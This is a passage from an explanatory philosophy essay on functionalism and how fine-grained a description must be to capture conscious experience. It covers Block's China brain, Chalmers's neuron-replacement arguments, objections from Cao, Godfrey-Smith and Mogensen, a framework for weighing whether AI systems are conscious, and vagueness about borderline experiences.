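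Pelczar thinks Blockhead would have beliefs and desires just like the original person's. On this view, beliefs and desires depend only on how the neurons that send signals out of the brain respond to the neurons that receive signals from the body. This grain is slightly finer than behaviour, since a completely paralysed person can still have the right connections between these two groups of neurons. One of Pelczar's arguments is that natural selection favoured intelligence for what it made bodies do, and favoured the brain's inner wiring only as a means to that. But a trait can itself be the means to the effect it was selected for. Natural selection favoured digestion because it gets nutrients into the blood, and an animal that gets the same nutrients from a drip isn't digesting. Pelczar acknowledges that critics can say something similar about thinking, but finds no good reason to believe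 them.

### A billion people with radios

Requiring the right inner states rules out Blockhead, but Block thinks it still allows too many things to count as having minds. He imagines that the government of China agrees to imitate one person's mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one entry from a table, like Putnam's, that describes the person's functional organisation. Satellites display a letter for the current state. If the letter is G and a certain signal arrives from an artificial body, one citizen sends the body a signal and changes the letter to M. Otherwise, that citizen does nothing. Together the citizens have the same functional organisation as the person, so if pain is a state in the table, the nation can be in pain.

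Block doubts this, especially for states like pain that feel a certain way. He admits that intuition is a poor guide, because a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem a likely place for pain either. But we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we have no such evidence about nations. The artificial body's screams aren't good evidence of pain, because somebody designed the system to imitate a person. These are fair reasons for doubt, but they don't show that the nation would feel nothing.

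A functionalist could require a closer match with human psychology, as scientists describe it. Block objects by imagining Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and read our novels. Psychologists then discover that the Martians rely on memory where we calculate, and reason from many rules where we use few. He thinks it would be chauvinist to conclude that the Martians have no beliefs. Inputs and outputs are also hard to specify. Describing them in terms of arms and legs excludes snakes, and describing them in terms of neurons excludes machines. But if they are left unspecified, a wealthy enough person could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits followed the right pattern, and functionalism would then imply that the economy has a mind.

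At the finest grain, a creature has Ann's headache only if its molecules are arranged as hers are. This excludes Martians and octopuses, and probably Ann herself a second later, because the molecules in her brain never stop moving. Such a view is a type identity theory with types so narrow that each might have only one token. Identity theorists avoid this by grouping similar brain states together, but then they also have to say which differences to ignore. Bechtel and Mundale recommend describing minds and brains at the same grain, but that doesn't settle which grain to use.

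### Replacing Ann's neurons

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to settle the question with a different thought experiment. He defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. To specify an organisation, we have to say:

- how many components the system has;
- how many states each component can be in;
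- how the next state of each component, and the system's outputs, depend on earlier states and on inputs.

As with Putnam's table, it doesn't matter what the components are made of. The grain must be fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might be too.

Suppose surgeons replace all of Ann's neurons, one by one, with silicon chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Her brain's organisation stays the same, so she goes on complaining about her headache. If the all-silicon brain has no experiences, then Ann's experiences either vanished suddenly at some point or faded gradually.

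If Ann's experiences vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience, and no fundamental law we know of has such sudden jumps. If they faded, then at some stage Ann said and believed that her head was throbbing but felt only a mild twinge. She would have been rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the headache stays the same. John Searle suggested that such a patient might realise with horror that she was going blind, while hearing her own voice say that she saw a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could be this horror, since her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway.

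Chalmers's second argument concerns people like Ann and Bob in the last section, who have the same organisation but see different colours. If a chip copy of Ann saw blue where she sees red, and her neurons were replaced with chips in ten equal steps, at least one step would have to make a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue. Surgeons could install the chips for that step alongside the neurons they replace, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch repeatedly would keep changing the colour Ann sees when she looks at an apple, and she wouldn't notice. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He allows that the argument can't exclude tiny differences, such as between two almost identical shades of red.

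He accepts that the principle applies to people with radios, and that if they took over from Ann's neurons one by one, her experiences would survive. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so a billion people would each have to replace about a hundred.

Running the experiment would add little evidence, because Ann's organisation guarantees that she will report no change, whether or not there is one. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also reports an objection from Block. Chalmers says that nothing in the half-replaced patient is malfunctioning, but if her introspection gets her experiences completely wrong, that looks like a malfunction. Denying this because her organisation is normal assumes that organisation is all that matters. So the argument shows what an opponent has to accept, not that the opponent is wrong, and Chalmers claims no more for it.

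Chalmers can accept the result and remain a property dualist because the replacement argument concerns only which physical features experience goes with. It doesn't show whether the laws connecting them could have been different, and he thinks they could, as his zombie argument requires. The argument also starts from the observed fact that Ann is conscious, so it can't show that a system organised like her had to be conscious. Similarly, the feeling that Broad's law produces in the toy brain will survive when chips replace all four cells, but it will still be something extra to the physical system.

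### What a neuron does

The thought experiment assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that few materials could, because the processes that keep a brain alive are hard to separate from the ones that carry information. For example, neurons also use ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as a signal. Blood vessels signal to nerve fibres with nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Neurons also change as they work, which affects how they respond later. Each additional function that a replacement must perform narrows the range of suitable materials. Cao suspects that no green material could do all that a brain does, even though the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function.

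Cao's argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experiences, because the principle doesn't imply that chips could have that organisation. Cao is more optimistic about reproducing a few specific abilities in other materials than about reproducing a whole mind. Pelczar distinguishes this position from Block's. Block suspects that biology contributes something to consciousness besides its function, whereas Cao thinks biology matters only because nothing else can perform the function. Pelczar thinks most of the details Cao describes are unnecessary, because only the neurons at the brain's inputs and outputs have to behave as before. This mostly sidesteps Cao's argument, since Cao thinks that what happens between the inputs and outputs is part of the function.

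Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) credits Cao with prompting a more basic objection, that no system made of different material would be an exact functional duplicate of a brain. Suppose a chip responds a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced. It does the same thing as the neuron if we measure in tenths of a second, but not if we measure in milliseconds. Sameness of function is a matter of degree, so it makes little sense to ask how accurate the timing of a "perfect" duplicate has to be. As the surgeons replace more neurons, small differences will build up in Ann's brain and behaviour, and we can no longer assume that her experiences stay the same.

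Chalmers has replied that neurons are unreliable anyway. Suppose a neuron fires 8 to 12 milliseconds after a signal, and the chip replacing it always fires after 10. The neuron could have produced any one of the chip's responses, so a close approximation seems good enough. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so the differences accumulate. In this example, the neuron and the chip would also differ over a thousand responses, because only the neuron's timing would vary. Engineers could make the chip vary and learn too, but then they would be copying the neuron at a finer grain.

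Godfrey-Smith proposes that experience depends partly on electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of a nervous system. In one experiment, fruit flies saw two objects flickering at different rates and usually attended to the larger one. When the researchers stimulated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and a rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker. Flies have no cortex, so Godfrey-Smith concludes that the layout of a brain may matter less than this kind of activity. The experiment tested attention, which is only indirect evidence about experience. But if the proposal is right, a description that captures experience must be fine about a brain's electrical activity but can be coarse about its layout, so choosing a grain means choosing which details to keep as well as how many.

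### Sorting theories by their grain

In September 2026, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues used coarse-graining in *From cacophony to hierarchy* to compare theories of consciousness and to assess AI systems. They start with Marr's three levels and treat each higher level as a coarse-graining of the one below. The middle level groups all systems that follow the same steps, whatever their hardware, and the coarsest groups all systems that do the same task, whatever steps they follow.

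For each theory, the researchers look for the critical level, which is the coarsest description that keeps everything relevant to experience. Behaviourists choose the coarsest of Marr's three levels, people who think the mind is a kind of program choose the middle one, and people who think biology is essential choose the finest. The researchers then split the finest level into a system's physical causal structure, the workings of a living organism, and the organism's relations with its surroundings, which makes five levels in total. They claim only that existing theories disagree at these points, not that nature has exactly five levels.

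Chandaria and colleagues also don't say which level is right. To assess a system, they estimate how likely it is to have what each level requires, then average the estimates, giving more weight to levels that are more likely to be critical. As a simplified example, suppose a system has a 0.5 chance of following the right steps and a 0.02 chance of working like a living organism. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.40. Reversing the weights gives about 0.12. In their examples, the figure for current language models ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the weights and on how they read the evidence. They present this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, not as a finding about how likely the models are to be conscious.

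The method assumes that laws connect a system's features to its experiences and that researchers can discover these laws. Physicalists can accept this, and so can dualists who believe in laws connecting brain and mind. The method excludes the view that experiences have no effects, because such experiences would leave no evidence. Kim accepted this view for the qualities of experience. The researchers say they exclude such views for practical reasons, without claiming the views are false.

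They also assume that each theory has a single critical level, and they call this assumption an idealisation. If a theory needs details from several levels, they assign it to the finest. This rule would record that Godfrey-Smith's theory needs fine electrical detail, but not that it is less strict about the brain's layout.

The same framework shows why Searle's well-known comparison doesn't settle the matter. Searle argued that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a computer simulation of a hurricane makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain would have experiences depends on whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition, which is the original question about grain.

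### Borderline headaches

Coarse-grained states often have vague boundaries. Each cell in the toy brain is either on or off, so there is always a definite answer to whether at least two are on. A real neuron's voltage varies continuously, so there may be no fact about whether enough neurons are active enough for the brain to be in a given coarse-grained state. We could choose an exact cut-off, but it would be arbitrary. Yet it seems that Ann either has a headache or doesn't, since even a very faint headache is a headache. Porter argues from this contrast that states of consciousness have an exactness that coarse-grained states lack. If headaches never have borderline cases and a certain group of brain states does, then having a headache is not the same as being in a state from that group.

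Porter mentions the obvious reply that states of mind may be vague too. Mogensen uses it against the replacement argument. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and a brain must be made of living tissue. After surgeons replace many of Ann's neurons, it may be unclear whether what she has still counts as a brain. Mogensen suggests that it is then indeterminate whether she has her original experience, but that she definitely has no other. On this view, she never definitely has a faded headache that she mistakes for a throbbing one.

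For example, suppose there are three acceptable definitions of "brain", which require at least 40%, 50% and 60% of the original neurons. "Ann has her headache" is true on all three when she has 70% left and false on all three when she has 30%. When she has 55%, it is true on only two, so it is neither simply true nor simply false. On each definition, the loss of a different neuron ends the headache, so we can't truly say of any particular neuron that losing it ends the headache. Oddly, "the loss of some neuron ends the headache" is still true, because it is true on every definition.

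Mogensen admits that the proposal needs experience to depend on one pattern across the whole brain. If sight and hearing depended on separate patches of tissue, Ann might lose her sight while she could definitely still hear, and she would still insist that she could see. She would then be conscious but badly mistaken about her experiences, as in Chalmers's original case. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, also find it intuitive that consciousness has no borderline cases. A borderline headache is hard to imagine, because we tend to imagine a faint one instead.

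Another possibility is that only our concept of experience is vague. Papineau's doubts about whether fish are conscious suggest this. Ann learned to think about headaches by having them, which gave her no rule for deciding whether a brain that is half silicon has one. If only the concept is vague, a complete account of such a brain would leave nothing out, and we would just have to decide whether to call its state a headache. Anyone who thinks there must be a further fact about whether it hurts will reject this.

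Vagueness is also a problem for dualists if their laws link experiences to coarse-grained states. A law with a sharp threshold would produce the sudden jumps that Chalmers finds implausible, and a law without one would allow borderline experiences. Dualists can avoid both by linking experience to some exact fundamental quantity, but then their laws no longer link it to coarse-grained states.

### The same grain with and without dualism

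Physicalists and dualists can agree on how fine the description must be. David Lewis and David Armstrong thought that what matters about a mental state is how it connects the body's inputs with its outputs, and they identified even the feel of a pain with something that plays this role. Pelczar also thinks that experience depends only on inputs and outputs, but he holds that a law of nature connects experience to them and that this law could have been different. Physicalist functionalists and Chalmers have the same disagreement about descriptions at the level of neurons. In both cases, the two sides can agree about which creatures and machines feel pain and still disagree about dualism.

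The choice of grain affects how attractive dualism is. The basic laws of physics concern quantities like mass and charge. A basic law about the organisation of a hundred billion neurons would seem unlike them, and Chalmers doesn't think his principle is basic. He expects it to follow from a deeper law that nobody has found yet. A physicalist who chooses the same grain doesn't need a deeper law, but has to explain why a system with that organisation couldn't fail to be in pain.
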